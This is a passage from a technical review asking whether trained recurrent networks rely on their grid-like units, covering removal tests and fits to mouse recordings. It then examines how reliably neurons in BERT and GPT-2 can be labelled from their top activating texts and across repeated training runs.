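| Many | Either | Either | Place cells |

Grid cells appear in only two of these cases, and both require path integration. Even in this theory, path integration is not enough to produce grid cells, because place cells can also do it if there are enough neurons (last row). The table gives the best codes for particular losses, but it doesn't show how often a recurrent network would learn them in training.

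### Training without reported positions

Dorrell and Whittington know of only two models in which several aligned modules emerge without being built in. One is the model they developed with Latham and Behrens. The other is a recurrent network from the group behind the 11,000-network sweep, described by Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues in *Self-Supervised Learning of Representations for Space Generates Multi-Modular Grid Cells* (2023). This network was trained without a target code. It receives velocities, and a small second network converts each velocity into the matrix that updates the activity. After each update, the model sets negative activities to zero and rescales the activity vector to length one.

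For each training step, the program draws one sequence of velocities and shuffles it into many different orders. The resulting paths all start and end at the same points and often cross in between. The velocities alone show which moments on different paths correspond to the same place, so training needs no absolute positions. The objective is a weighted sum of four terms:

$$
\begin{aligned}
L_{\text{sep}} &= \sum_{\lVert x-x'\rVert>\sigma_x} e^{-\lVert g-g'\rVert^2/2\sigma_g^2} &
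L_{\text{inv}} &= \sum_{\lVert x-x'\rVert<\sigma_x} \lVert g-g'\rVert^2 \\
L_{\text{cap}} &= -\lVert \bar g\rVert^2 &
L_{\text{iso}} &= \operatorname{Var}\!\left(\frac{\lVert g_t-g_{t-1}\rVert}{\lVert v_t\rVert}\right)
\end{aligned}
$$

The separation loss is the nonlinear coding loss again, and separates the codes for places more than $\sigma_x$ apart. The invariance loss pulls together codes for the same place reached by different paths, which forces the network to path-integrate. The capacity loss rewards a long average activity vector $\bar g$, which pulls all the codes together. Its purpose is to make the training area use as little of the available code space as possible, leaving room for places the network hasn't visited, although it seems to work against separation. The last term is a form of conformal isometry for short steps.

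The network in the paper's main example developed three modules. Its training paths stayed within 1.2 metres of their starting point, but the units kept the same lattice spacings in boxes 2, 3 and 4 metres wide. This is an advance on networks trained with place-cell targets, which tend to do badly outside the training arena.

Schaeffer and colleagues also removed ingredients one at a time. Without the capacity loss, only one module remained, even though the separation loss was still nonlinear. So a nonlinear loss and path integration don't guarantee several modules in a trained network. Reducing $\sigma_g$ produced place-like maps, and removing other key ingredients destroyed the spatial tuning.

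They varied the main settings by roughly half an order of magnitude and found several modules throughout that range, but lacked the computing power to search further. This test was far narrower than the one they had applied to other groups' models. They also list as an open question what determines whether the lattices are square or triangular.

### Other learning rules, two agents and masked input

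Tang and colleagues trained predictive coding networks, which use a different learning rule, and these developed grid-like lattices. The networks still had to reproduce centre-surround place cells, so the experiment doesn't test whether the lattices would form with a different target. The path-integrating version developed a single aligned module, as ordinary networks do.

In *Not So Griddy* (2024), Redman and colleagues changed the task by training recurrent networks to track two agents moving in the same space. These networks had weaker grid responses and stronger border responses than networks that tracked one agent, and units became tuned to the position of one agent relative to the other. The networks were still path-integrating, so even a modest extension of the task can make grids less prominent.

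The most natural objective so far is probably the one in *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields*, by Zhaoze Wang and colleagues. Their simulated animal receives 1,024 sensory signals that vary smoothly across a 2.2-metre arena. At each step, the program replaces a random share of the signals with their averages. The network receives the remaining signals and the animal's turning and speed, but not its position, and has to predict all the signals at the next step.

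Half of its 2,048 units receive these inputs directly, and the others receive input only from other units. Each unit either excites or inhibits all the units it connects to, as most neurons do (Dale's law). Both place-like and grid-like units developed, and most of the grid-like ones receive no direct input. The average autocorrelogram of the grid-like units has six clear peaks. If their grids had random orientations, averaging would have blurred the peaks into a ring, so the six peaks are better evidence of a shared lattice than the number of units above a threshold.

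That number varies enormously:

| Network | Grid-score threshold | Grid-like units |
|---|---|---|
| Standard settings, main example | 0.3 | 58 |
| The same network | 0.1 | 542 |
| Standard settings, ten seeds | 0.3 | 30.0 on average (standard deviation 19.2) |
| Without Dale's law | 0.3 | 3 |
| With a learned offset for each unit | 0.3 | 0 |
| 512 units with direct input | 0.3 | 68 |
| 768 units with direct input | 0.3 | 43 |
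| 1,280 units with direct input | 0.3 | 94 |
| 1,536 units with direct input | 0.3 | 12 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.3 to 0.1 raises the share of grid-like units from 3% to 26%, but Wang and colleagues don't compare either percentage with results from smoothed noise or an untrained network.

Most of the other differences in the table are hard to interpret because each modified network seems to be a single run. The main example has 58 grid-like units, about 1.5 standard deviations above the average across seeds of the standard network, and the network without Dale's law has 3, about 1.4 standard deviations below it. Chance could therefore account for a good part of the drop. Wang and colleagues suggest that the network with 1,536 input-driven units had only 12 grid-like units because too few units were left without direct input, but 12 is within one standard deviation of the standard network's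 average.

Masking and noise affected the balance between the two types of unit. Wang and colleagues trained one network at each of 1,000 combinations of masking, noise and the rate at which activity decays, and counted units using the 0.1 threshold. Grid-like units were more common when there was more noise. With heavy masking, they did not appear, and place-like units spread to the part of the network without direct input. The abstract's statement that both kinds coexist across all 1,000 configurations is therefore too strong. The sweep covered masking from 0 to 90% and noise levels from 0 to 0.45. The standard network used 20% masking, but its noise level of 0.8 was well above the range tested. The paper doesn't report how many units would pass the stricter 0.3 threshold at each level of masking.

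Grid-like units also appeared when the network received no motion signals. Wang and colleagues suggest that the network could infer its movement from changes in its sensory input. If so, it still used movement to update its estimate of its position, but without the velocity signals that define path integration in the usual setup.

### Were the extra terms chosen because they give grids?

Dorrell and Whittington conclude that networks "robustly learn grid cells" when trained to path-integrate and encode position under biological constraints, mainly nonnegative and low activity. Schaeffer and colleagues had concluded from their sweep that training on path integration almost never produces grid cells without a special target. These claims are compatible, since both sides accept that path integration alone is not enough, and it can still be enough when combined with position encoding and the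 biological constraints. Schaeffer's group has since produced one of the review's best examples.

But "robustly" is too strong for ordinary recurrent networks. The sweep included networks that path-integrated, reported plain Gaussian place cells, and used ReLU units, which cannot have negative activity. These networks appear to meet most of the review's conditions, but they had no lattices. Dorrell and Whittington acknowledge that the exact set of necessary constraints is still unclear, especially for standard networks. Their conclusion fits models with velocity-dependent matrices much better, and those models also tend to include a distance-preserving term, a limit on capacity, or both.

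Some of the added conditions have good reasons unrelated to lattices. Neurons can't fire at negative rates, and animals do path-integrate. The case for conformal isometry is less settled. A map that preserves distances would be useful, but Xu and colleagues treat it as an open question whether preserving distances is a separate goal for the brain or a consequence of navigating in flat space.

Other terms were chosen at least partly because they produce grids. Dorrell and Whittington say they used a nonlinear loss because linear losses failed to produce several modules, though it also makes sense for a loss to stop separating positions that are already distinct. Schaeffer and colleagues began with a list of known properties of the grid code and looked for a "minimally sufficient subset for grid cell emergence". Replacing the sum of activities in Pettersen's loss with the corresponding sum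 of squares removes the triangular lattices, and Dorrell and Whittington call this an unsolved mathematical puzzle.

This kind of search is reasonable, because working out which problem grid cells solve requires trying objectives and keeping the ones that give grids. But the lattices can't then count as independent evidence for the objective, because they were the reason for choosing it. A match with something that played no part in the choice would be better evidence. Dorrell and Whittington give one example, in which the nonlinear coding argument predicts that successive modules should be rotated by small angles relative to one another, and recordings from animals match this prediction. The ratios between grid spacings are less helpful so far, because several theories with different predictions all seem to fit the measurements.

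## Do the networks need their grid units? Removal tests and fits to brain recordings

A trained network may have grid-like units but track position by other means, with the lattices as a by-product of its target code. The most direct check is to silence these units in a removal test. Banino and colleagues ran such a test on their agent's memory of a goal. Later studies tested path integration itself, and two of them found that it relied heavily on units with striped firing patterns.

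### Stripes before lattices

Cueva and Wei had already noticed band-like units, which are active in parallel stripes across the floor. The activity of such a unit depends only on how far the animal has moved across the stripes. Suppose that the stripes run north to south and repeat every 50 cm. A step of 10 cm east takes the animal through a fifth of the cycle, and a step north changes nothing. In general, a step *d* changes the phase φ, the animal's place within the cycle, by the rule

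$$\varphi(t+1) = \varphi(t) + k\cdot d$$

where *k* points across the stripes and has length 2π divided by their spacing.

A group of band-like units whose stripes share a direction and spacing, but are each shifted a little from the next, can store this phase as a bump of activity on a ring. Velocity signals push the bump around the ring, much as they push the blobs across Burak and Fiete's sheet. Two rings with stripes in different directions are enough to track movement in two dimensions. If the two sets of stripes are 60 degrees apart, their crests cross at the points of a triangular lattice, so a unit that is active only at the crossings looks like a grid cell.

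Chu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Unfolding the Black Box of Recurrent Neural Networks for Path Integration*, found a similar division of labour in a trained network. They sorted the units by their maps, cut the connections between groups, and analysed the dynamics of each group. Velocity signals reached the band-like units first. The band-like and grid-like units then worked together to integrate the movement, and the grid-like units passed the position to the output. Chu and colleagues then built a circuit by hand in which rings of band cells feed a population of grid cells.

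Dorrell and Whittington attribute the result to the target code. In their account, the network splits a two-dimensional problem into two one-dimensional ones, which the band-like units solve. It then combines the bands into lattices because training on a centre-surround target favours them. The grid-like units would therefore be useful mainly for reporting position in the form the experimenters chose, and might have no use with a different target.

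Cutting connections can distinguish a failure of path integration from a failure of output, but silencing whole units can't. If accuracy drops when the grid-like units are silenced, the network may no longer compute its position correctly, or it may still compute the position but be unable to output it.

### Removing lattices and removing bands

In *Coherently remapping toroidal cells but not Grid cells are responsible for path integration* (2023), Schøyen, Pettersen and colleagues silenced units in a plain recurrent network like those Sorscher's group had used, with 4,096 units and centre-surround targets. They trained it in three environments of the same shape. Each had its own random arrangement of place-cell centres, because real place cells often change their firing locations when an animal moves to a new room.

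The researchers sorted the units into 18 clusters and found three, containing 604 units, whose joint activity lay on a torus. Most of these units had bands, and only 56 were among the 604 units with the highest grid scores, fewer than the roughly 89 expected by chance. Bands can produce a torus because a position on one ring together with a position on another defines a point on a torus. A torus in a network's activity is therefore not a sign of grid-like units.

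Removing the units with the highest grid scores harmed path integration about as much as removing random units. Removing units from the torus group did much more damage. Removing 200 of them, less than 5% of the layer, broke down the torus and left the network hardly able to path-integrate. The torus stayed intact when 200 random units were removed.

Dorrell and Whittington say the finding shows that the network can path-integrate without its grid cells. The measurements support a slightly weaker claim, that high-scoring grid-like units are no more important than randomly chosen ones. The comparison also somewhat favours the torus group, because Schøyen and colleagues chose that group for what its members do together but ranked the grid-like units individually. Removing many units from one ring can eliminate a whole variable, while the grid-like units that remain after a removal may still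 cover every position. Removing two of the other clusters also significantly affected accuracy, so the band-like units are not the only ones that matter.

The result also differs from what Sorscher and colleagues saw in a similar network trained in one room. In that network, the activity was closer to a torus when the analysis kept only units with high grid scores. In the three-room network, the activity of the high-scoring units formed no simple shape. Training in several rooms may have changed how the network divides its computation among units.

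Schøyen and colleagues nevertheless write that the appearance of grid cells suggests they are necessary for solving path integration optimally. That doesn't follow from their experiment, because the same kind of target produces lattices in models that never path-integrate.

A removal test on gated networks gave a milder result. In *Explaining heterogeneity in medial entorhinal cortex with task-driven neural networks*, Nayebi, Attinger and colleagues (2021) trained an LSTM and a simpler gated network, the UGRNN, to report the activity of simulated place cells. They silenced all units above a given grid score and compared the effect with that of silencing the same number of low-scoring units, drawn at random 100 times. At a threshold of 0.3, they removed 21 to 24% of a layer, but performance fell by at most a few percent. The UGRNN depended slightly more on its grid-like units than on the others,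 and the LSTM slightly less. At stricter thresholds, the two kinds of removal did similar damage, but they involved fewer units, so a difference would have been harder to detect.

We can infer little about any particular group of units from losses this small, since the remaining units evidently carry much the same information. Schøyen's test is more informative because one of its removals did cripple the network, which shows that the method could detect an important group. Removing the units with the highest grid scores did not have that effect.

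### A path integrator without grid-like units

Most of the 11,000 networks in the sweep tracked position without lattices, but that study gave little detail on what their units did instead. Pettersen, Schøyen and colleagues (2025) examined this more closely in their own network in *Learning place cells and remapping by decoding the cognitive map*. Its recurrent layer feeds an output layer, and a fixed rule turns the output into coordinates. The rule first gives each output unit a centre, the average of the animal's locations weighted by the unit's activity at each one. The position estimate is then the average of these centres, weighted by each unit's current activity. If only two units are active, one centred at 0.4 metres with activity 3 and the other at 1.0 metres with activity 1, the estimate is (3 × 0.4 + 1 × 1.0)/4 = 0.55 metres.

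Training minimised the squared error of this estimate plus a penalty on activity in the recurrent layer. Many of the output units came to resemble place cells, although the training rule did not require it. The recurrent units mostly resembled border cells, and no grid-like units developed.

This network path-integrates, encodes position, and has low, nonnegative activity. Dorrell and Whittington say that recurrent networks robustly learn grid cells under these conditions, so this network is a clear counterexample, at least for ordinary recurrent networks.

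It is weaker evidence about path integration in the strict sense. The network does not receive a starting position, so it must infer its location by moving around and learning the shape of the room. Walls help with this, which probably explains the border-like units. A network that can use the walls has less need for a precise running total of its movements.

In open rooms, the centres of this network's place-like units clustered at the points of a hexagonal lattice, although no single unit's map contained one. Grid scores are computed one unit at a time, so they would miss this pattern. Pettersen and colleagues found preliminary signs of similar clustering among place cells in mice.

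### Spatial units in networks that only see

Border-like and place-like units don't require a navigation task either. In *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, Luo, Mok and Love showed networks built to recognise objects views of a virtual laboratory from 289 locations, with 24 directions at each. Many units met standard criteria for place cells, border cells or head-direction cells, and many met more than one. Such units also appeared in untrained networks with random weights.

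The researchers then trained linear decoders to read location, heading and distance to the nearest wall from a layer's activity. Trained on views from 30% of the locations, the decoders did far better than chance on the rest, even when the network itself was untrained. A camera image changes gradually as the camera moves, so almost any smooth transformation of the image carries information about place.

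In the removal test, researchers removed the units that best fitted each cell type and trained a new decoder on the rest. Accuracy hardly changed, and removing random units had a similar effect. Removing the units with the largest weights in the original decoder reduced accuracy more, but much of the information still remained.

This is good evidence that place-like tuning can arise without a spatial task. It is less useful for judging function, because these networks never navigated and had no spatial function to lose. The removal test shows that the information is spread over many units, which can make up for the missing ones once a new decoder is trained. Luo, Mok and Love also didn't look for grid cells, which have a much more specific pattern than a place field or a preference for walls, so their result can't show that grid patterns arise as easily.

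In all these experiments, how striking a unit's map looked was a poor guide to how much the network depended on that unit. The units that mattered most in Schøyen's network had plain striped maps, and the experimenters found them by looking at what groups of units did together.

### Why mice may need grid cells anyway

In mice, disrupting grid cells impairs path integration. The best evidence comes from Gil and colleagues (2018), who removed NMDA receptors and so disrupted grid cells while leaving other spatially selective cells intact. Mice with genetic changes that mimic Alzheimer's disease also have disrupted grid cells and poor path integration, but those changes affect much else in the brain.

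*Grid cells accurately track movement during path integration-based navigation despite switching reference frames* reports recordings consistent with this, made while animals navigated by their own movements. But tracking movement is still a form of tuning, so experiments that interfere with the cells are better evidence of whether the animal uses them.

The results from mice and networks are compatible because they concern different circuits. A network that integrates with band-like units shows that path integration is possible without relying on grid cells, but not that mice do it that way. The estimated connections in real brains fit the attractor model, in which the grid system integrates. Dorrell and Whittington conclude that brains and standard trained networks seem to use fundamentally different mechanisms, and they consider the reason an open question.

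The interventions also differ, because silencing a network's highest-scoring units leaves many other units with partial lattices in place, whereas the receptor change disrupted the whole grid system and acted on every cell in the region that uses the receptor. The surviving spatial cells make general damage an unlikely explanation, but the change could still have damaged an unmeasured population that normally supports both the lattices and the behaviour. If band-like cells provided input to the grid cells in mice, as in Chu's circuit, disrupting them might impair both.

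The tests also demand different things of mice and networks. A mouse has noisy neurons and must find its way back over some distance, while the networks mostly reported positions on simulated walks in a small, familiar arena, with exact velocities as input. Grid cells might help only when noise is high or the space is large, and these removal tests would not have revealed that.

### Predicting mouse neurons from network units

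Nayebi and colleagues also compared whole populations. Most cells in the medial entorhinal cortex are neither grid cells nor any other well-known type, and a comparison based on grid scores leaves them out. So the researchers tested how well a network's units could jointly predict the rate map of each recorded neuron, whatever its tuning.

They used 620 cells from 12 mice foraging in an open arena. For each cell, they used linear regression to approximate its rate map as a weighted sum of the network units' rate maps. They fitted the weights on a random 20% of locations and then predicted the cell's activity at the other 80%. The score was the median correlation between predicted and actual activity across cells.

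To see how high a score could reasonably be, they used the same method to predict one mouse's neurons from another's. Matching each neuron to its single most similar counterpart captured only about half of the variation. Using weighted sums of many neurons raised the correlation above 0.8. Cells without a recognisable type, which are the majority, were then as predictable as grid cells, so their activity is not just noise.

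The best network, a UGRNN with ReLU units trained to match simulated place cells, predicted the activity of mouse neurons almost as well as recordings from other mice did. When the researchers trained it in a larger arena than the mice's, it still captured about 90% of the variation that recordings from other mice could predict. Networks trained to report coordinates did considerably worse, as did untrained networks. A model consisting mostly of grid-like units fitted the population poorly, because most of the real cells don't fire in a grid pattern.

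The best network's distribution of grid scores was also statistically indistinguishable from that of the mice. But in most architectures, the untrained version matched the mice's distribution better than the trained one did, so the grid-score match is weak evidence that training on path integration made a network more like the brain.

### The dimensionality objection

The high scores puzzled Schaeffer and colleagues, because their own sweep had given them reasons to think such networks were poor models of the brain. They suspected that the regression scores reflected a more general property, which was how many different shapes a network's rate maps could produce when added together.

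A regression can predict only weighted sums of the maps it is given. If all the units in a network have the same map, the regression can scale that map but can't change its shape. Each additional independent map widens the range of shapes it can produce. A network with many independent maps might therefore fit a mouse's neurons well even if it worked very differently from the mouse's brain.

To measure this richness, Schaeffer and colleagues used the participation ratio. A principal component analysis of the population's activity gives a set of directions and, for each direction *r*, an eigenvalue $\lambda_r$, which is the amount of variance along it. The participation ratio is

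$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_r \lambda_r\right)^2}{\sum_r \lambda_r^2}$$

For eigenvalues of 4, 1 and 1, the sum is 6 and the sum of squares is 16 + 1 + 1 = 18, so the ratio is 6²/18 = 2. The activity varies in three directions, but so unevenly that it counts as two-dimensional. Three equal eigenvalues would give 3, and a single nonzero one would give 1. The measure depends only on how evenly the variance is spread, because multiplying all the eigenvalues by the same number doesn't change it.

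In 2022 Schaeffer and colleagues trained the five architectures that Nayebi's group had compared, using ReLU units and five seeds each. Architectures with higher participation ratios, a measure of dimensionality, had higher published scores. Schaeffer's group had no access to the code for the original regressions, so they had to compare the dimensionality of their own networks with the scores of Nayebi's networks. They warned that the correlation was not yet strong evidence.

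They also predicted the same trend in other senses and species. Schaeffer and colleagues reported in 2023 that two independent groups had found it, one by comparing image networks with recordings from macaque visual cortex and the other by comparing audio networks with brain scans of people listening to sounds. In all three cases, the fit improved roughly linearly with the logarithm of the participation ratio, so going from 5 dimensions to 10 improves the fit about as much as going from 10 to 20.

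Testing on locations left out of the fit doesn't fully answer the objection, because rate maps are smooth and the fitting locations were scattered at random over the floor. With 20% of the squares used for fitting, the chance that none of a square's eight neighbours was used is 0.8⁸, or about 17%. So roughly five in six of the test squares away from the walls touch a square used in the fit. Predicting them mostly means filling small gaps, which any rich set of smooth maps may do well.

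However, the controls in Nayebi's study suggest that good predictions depend on more than richness. Predictions based directly on the simulated place cells, which tile the whole arena, captured only about half of the explainable variation. The critics' comparison covered trained networks, so it doesn't show whether low dimensionality accounts for the poor scores of these controls or of the untrained networks.

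Dimensionality could also be a proxy for another property. Networks that tracked position more accurately tended to fit the mouse data better, with a correlation of 0.73 across Nayebi's models. If accurate networks also have higher-dimensional activity, a plot of fit against dimensionality can't show which property matters. Real neural activity may also be high-dimensional, in which case a network that shares this property is more like the brain, though only in a very general way. A better test would run the same regression on smoothed random maps matched to the best network's participation ratio. If the random maps fit as well, the network's high score would be almost no evidence about path integration.

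Schaeffer and colleagues cite two broader reasons to doubt the method. Han and colleagues put the correct network among the candidates and found that regression was poor at picking it out. And according to a theory by Canatar and colleagues, a network can score highly if its eigenvalues and those of the target are suitably related, even if their mechanisms are not at all similar.

Even a perfect score would not settle what role single units play. If two band-like units with maps $b_1$ and $b_2$ are replaced with units whose maps are $(b_1+b_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(b_1-b_2)/\sqrt{2}$, each unit's tuning changes, but every weighted sum of the old maps is also a weighted sum of the new ones. Ridge regression, which penalises the sum of the squared weights, makes exactly the same predictions from both pairs. Nayebi's procedure allowed other penalties, but for most neurons the selected penalty was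 close to ridge.

The method also cannot detect the one difference in mechanism for which there is direct evidence. In the brain, cells with both a grid pattern and a preferred heading appear to shift the activity as the animal moves. In the plain recurrent networks that Schøyen's and Chu's groups analyzed, band-like units did much of the shifting. A rate map averages a cell's activity over every visit to a location, regardless of the animal's heading, so it doesn't show how one state led to the next. A network could therefore reproduce all 620 maps and still update its estimate of position differently from a mouse.

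## Neurons in BERT and GPT-2: chosen examples and repeated training runs

A simulated animal can visit every square of a small arena, so a rate map can show a unit's average activity at every location. Nobody can run a language model on every possible text, so researchers usually run it on a large collection, record a neuron's activity, read the ten or so passages that activate the neuron most, and label it by what those passages have in common. If they all mention places in Canada, for example, the researchers call it a Canada neuron.

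Most of this work concerns neurons in a model's MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. These layers process text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. If *x* is the list of numbers that represents the current token and its context, a neuron in the language model GPT-2 computes

$$a = \sigma(w\cdot x + b)$$

where *w* and *b* are learned and σ brings most negative inputs close to zero. The neuron then adds a fixed list of output weights, multiplied by *a*, to the representation that later layers use. Top texts show what activates the neuron but not what its output does.

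Many neurons are polysemantic: they respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition. According to *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026), a model has to encode more concepts than it has dimensions, so it represents them as patterns across many neurons. For example, four neurons can mark four concepts if each concept has its own neuron, but six if each concept is marked by a pair. Each neuron then helps mark three concepts. If one of the three activates the neuron more strongly than the others do, the texts that activate it most will show only that concept.

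The texts that most strongly activate a neuron have the same weakness as the 25 most grid-like maps from Banino's network, since both are extremes from a large pool. The maps came from the most grid-like of many units, while the top texts are the best of perhaps 100,000 passages for a single unit. Papers on language models often show the top texts of the best neurons, which combines both kinds of selection.

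### One BERT neuron, three meanings

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed how badly top texts can mislead. BERT is a language model from Google that turns a sentence into lists of numbers. The researchers ran 624,712 sentences through it and, for each one, kept the 768 numbers that the final layer produced at a special marker token, a common way to summarise a sentence. They called each of the 768 a neuron. The sentences came from Quora questions, Wikipedia passages in a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and novels.

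Among the Quora questions, the sentences that activated neuron 221 most were about the meaning of songs. In the question-answering passages, the top sentences began with the dates of events, such as an air battle in 1940. In the novels, they described people pulling documents, business cards and radios out of pockets and bags. Someone who searched only one of these collections would have formed a clear but wrong idea of what the neuron responds to.

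To find out how common this was, annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. They knew which collection a set came from, but not whether it held top sentences or random ones. Some sets held the top sentences for a random direction, a randomly weighted sum of all 768 neurons.

| Source of the ten sentences | Number of sets | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% |
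| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% |

The patterns were mostly real, since random sentences rarely had them. But random directions produced them as often as neurons did, so a pattern in a neuron's top sentences is not evidence that the neuron is a more meaningful unit than a random direction. The random directions serve as a noise control, like the smoothed maps that matched Banino's units. Across the four collections, Bolukbasi and colleagues counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron.

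They traced the illusion to three causes. First, each collection occupies its own region of BERT's 768-dimensional space, and a simple classifier could identify a sentence's collection with high accuracy. The sentences furthest along an axis in one region therefore have little in common with those furthest along it in another. Second, BERT places similar sentences close together within a region, so the top sentences often come from one neighbourhood and resemble each other whatever the axis represents. Third, annotators differed in how many patterns they found, from 0.56 to 1.6 per direction.

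A few unusual sentences also ranked among the top activations for many neurons. The 1% of Quora questions furthest from the rest accounted for 48% of all top activations, and one question about a rap lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons. The illusion remained when the researchers removed such outliers.

Some neurons did carry information that held across collections. For each pair of a neuron and a word, the researchers checked whether the word became steadily more or less common as the neuron's activity rose. This was true of 27% of pairs in the novels but only 1.9% in all four collections. The 1.9% is far more than chance would produce, but most associations found in one collection did not hold in all the others.

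BERT's 768 output numbers are not MLP neurons, which limits how far the result extends. The function σ acts on each MLP neuron separately, which may make a model more likely to line up concepts with single neurons. No such function acts on each output number, so there is less reason to expect these numbers to have separate meanings.

### Scoring the labels

We can test a neuron's label by using it to predict the neuron's activity. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI automated both the labelling and the testing in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They labelled all 307,200 MLP neurons of GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. For each neuron, they gave GPT-4 the five excerpts, out of 60,000, with the highest activations, and GPT-4 wrote a short label. GPT-4 then received only the label and predicted the neuron's activity on other excerpts. They scored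 each label by the correlation between predicted and real activity.

OpenAI reported that the "vast majority" of labels scored poorly and that just over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3%, had labels scoring at least 0.8. Later layers seemed harder to explain. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, repeated the procedure on neurons drawn at random from every layer. GPT-4 wrote the labels, a weaker model predicted the activity, and the average score was 0.12.

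Lee and colleagues also tested neurons that had originally scored above 0.35, and these neurons averaged 0.23 the second time. The weaker predictor probably explains part of the drop. Selection may explain another part, because neurons chosen for high scores include some that scored well by chance on the excerpts used.

Even the highest-scoring labels were unreliable. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) counted roughly 1,700 neurons whose labels scored at least 0.8 and sampled 300 of them. They wrote new sentences that fitted each label and searched for others that activated the neuron. On average, a neuron activated on 64% of the examples that fitted its label, and only 50% of the examples that activated it fitted the label. One neuron labelled "days of the week" activated on "Wednesday" but not "Thursday", and also on a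 sentence about the Declaration of Independence.

A label with such errors can still get a high score because the scoring used only ten excerpts, five with top activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron is active only for "2000" but has the label "2000 and 2001". If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", there is about a 0.5% chance that any of the five random excerpts contains it. The label would almost always get a perfect score, although it is wrong about one of its two terms.

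Huang and colleagues counted any activity above zero, so their test was harsh on neurons that were strongly active for one topic and faintly active for many others. But top texts leave out those faint activations. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) makes the same criticism of studies that ask people to compare a label with a neuron's top inputs, and instead measures the correlation between the label and the neuron's activity across all inputs. EleutherAI, a research group, draws test examples from every tenth of the activation range and asks a language model which ones have the right words marked.

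Recent evidence suggests that the range of activations from which example texts are drawn matters a great deal. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) measured how easy it was to tell one unit's activating texts from another's. When they used only the texts that activated each unit most strongly, neurons did about as well as features from a transcoder, which is trained to replace an MLP layer using features that are rarely active. When they used texts from the whole range, the neurons did noticeably worse. So a neuron can have one clear meaning when it is most active and several meanings at lower activations.

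Huang and colleagues also tested whether the labelled neurons affected the model's output. For example, GPT-2 XL correctly completes the prompt "The year after 2023 is". If certain neurons encode the year, replacing their activity with their activity for "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. The researchers made such swaps for numbers, verbs, times and places, using the neurons whose labels scored highest for each concept.

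For most tasks, swapping those neurons had about as much effect as swapping random ones, though the labels helped somewhat for numbers. Swapping neurons chosen because their activity followed the concept in the test inputs had much larger effects, so the method could detect neurons that mattered. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by that criterion accounted for 80% of the effect. That was still hundreds of neurons, and Huang and colleagues found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the answer.

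### Neurons that recur across training runs

A neuron's tuning may also result from the random choices of one training run. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) looked for neurons whose tuning doesn't depend on the run by comparing five copies of GPT-2 medium trained with different random seeds. They recorded every neuron's activity on the same 100 million tokens. For each neuron in the first model, they found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the other four.

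Taking the best of 98,304 candidates favours high values, so the comparison needs a baseline that involves the same kind of search. The researchers replaced each layer of the other models with random mixtures of its neurons and searched those too. The excess correlation of neuron *i* is

$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m}\left(\max_j \rho_{ij}^{m} - \max_j \bar\rho_{ij}^{m}\right)$$

where *m* runs over the other four models, ρ is the correlation with a real neuron and $\bar\rho$ the correlation with a mixture. A neuron whose best matches average 0.75, against 0.20 for mixtures, has an excess of 0.55.

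The baseline mainly guards against mistaking shared information for a recurring neuron, since unrelated neurons would hardly ever correlate by chance over so many tokens. Two layers can carry the same information but divide it differently among their neurons, and a neuron in one layer might then correlate fairly well with many mixtures of the other layer's neurons. A correlation far above the baseline means that the neuron itself has recurred, not just the information.

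Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess was above 0.5, and acknowledged that there is no principled threshold. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 neurons, or about 1.3%, met this threshold. The share was similar in Pythia-160M, another small language model, but higher in GPT-2 small, at 4.16%.

Most universal neurons are easy to interpret. The most common kind responds to a single word or part of a word. For 18 of the 26 letters, at least one universal neuron responds most strongly to the letter itself and less strongly to tokens that begin with it. Other universal neurons respond to the previous token, the position in the text, a grammatical property such as the plural, or a topic such as medicine. Universal neurons are usually inactive and occasionally very active, whereas the activity of other neurons tends to follow a bell curve.

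The researchers then found from the output weights that universal neurons in later layers mostly raise or lower the probability of a set of related tokens. One neuron, for instance, raises the probability of numbers that look like years, from 1700 to 2050. In the last layers, neurons that lower probabilities become much more common, possibly to correct earlier overconfidence.

One neuron in the final layer of GPT-2 medium had large output weights but almost no direct effect on any particular token. When Gurnee and colleagues fixed its activity at higher values, the model's probabilities became more evenly spread while the ranking of tokens changed little. Twenty randomly chosen neurons from the last two layers had no comparable effect. This intervention is evidence of what the neuron does, which the texts that activate it most strongly would not have revealed.

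A follow-up, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), tracked such neurons during the training of five GPT-2 models. They appeared early and became more numerous, especially in deeper layers, and over 80% were still universal at later checkpoints. Silencing them made the models' predictions significantly worse, and silencing those in the first layer had a disproportionately large effect.

### What recurrence cannot show

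The test by Gurnee and colleagues is stricter than the 100 retrainings of Banino's network, which showed only that the *share* of grid-like units was stable. They matched individual neurons on identical texts, and a neuron whose tuning was an accident of one run would have no match in the others. But such a strict test can miss a code that recurs in a different form. Two grid modules with different orientations, for example, would barely correlate.

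If a neuron's tuning recurs across training runs with different seeds, that rules out the seed as its source, but the tuning could still come from something the runs share. All five models had the same architecture, training text and objective. Grid-like units that recur across seeds may likewise come from a shared target code.

In GPT-2, the closest counterpart to the target code may be the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens before the model receives it. It treats "on" with and without a preceding space as different tokens, and some universal neurons respond to only one of these versions. Such neurons depend on how the designers split text as well as on the language. Separating these two influences would require retraining with a different tokenizer and checking which neurons reappear. Gurnee and colleagues compared runs only within one model family, partly because differences in tokens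 make comparisons across families difficult.

A recurring neuron may still have several meanings. A correlation of 0.7 leaves about half of the variation unshared, so two matched neurons can respond similarly to common words but differently to rare ones. Gurnee and colleagues suggest such differences as one explanation for the many near-duplicate neurons they found within a single model.

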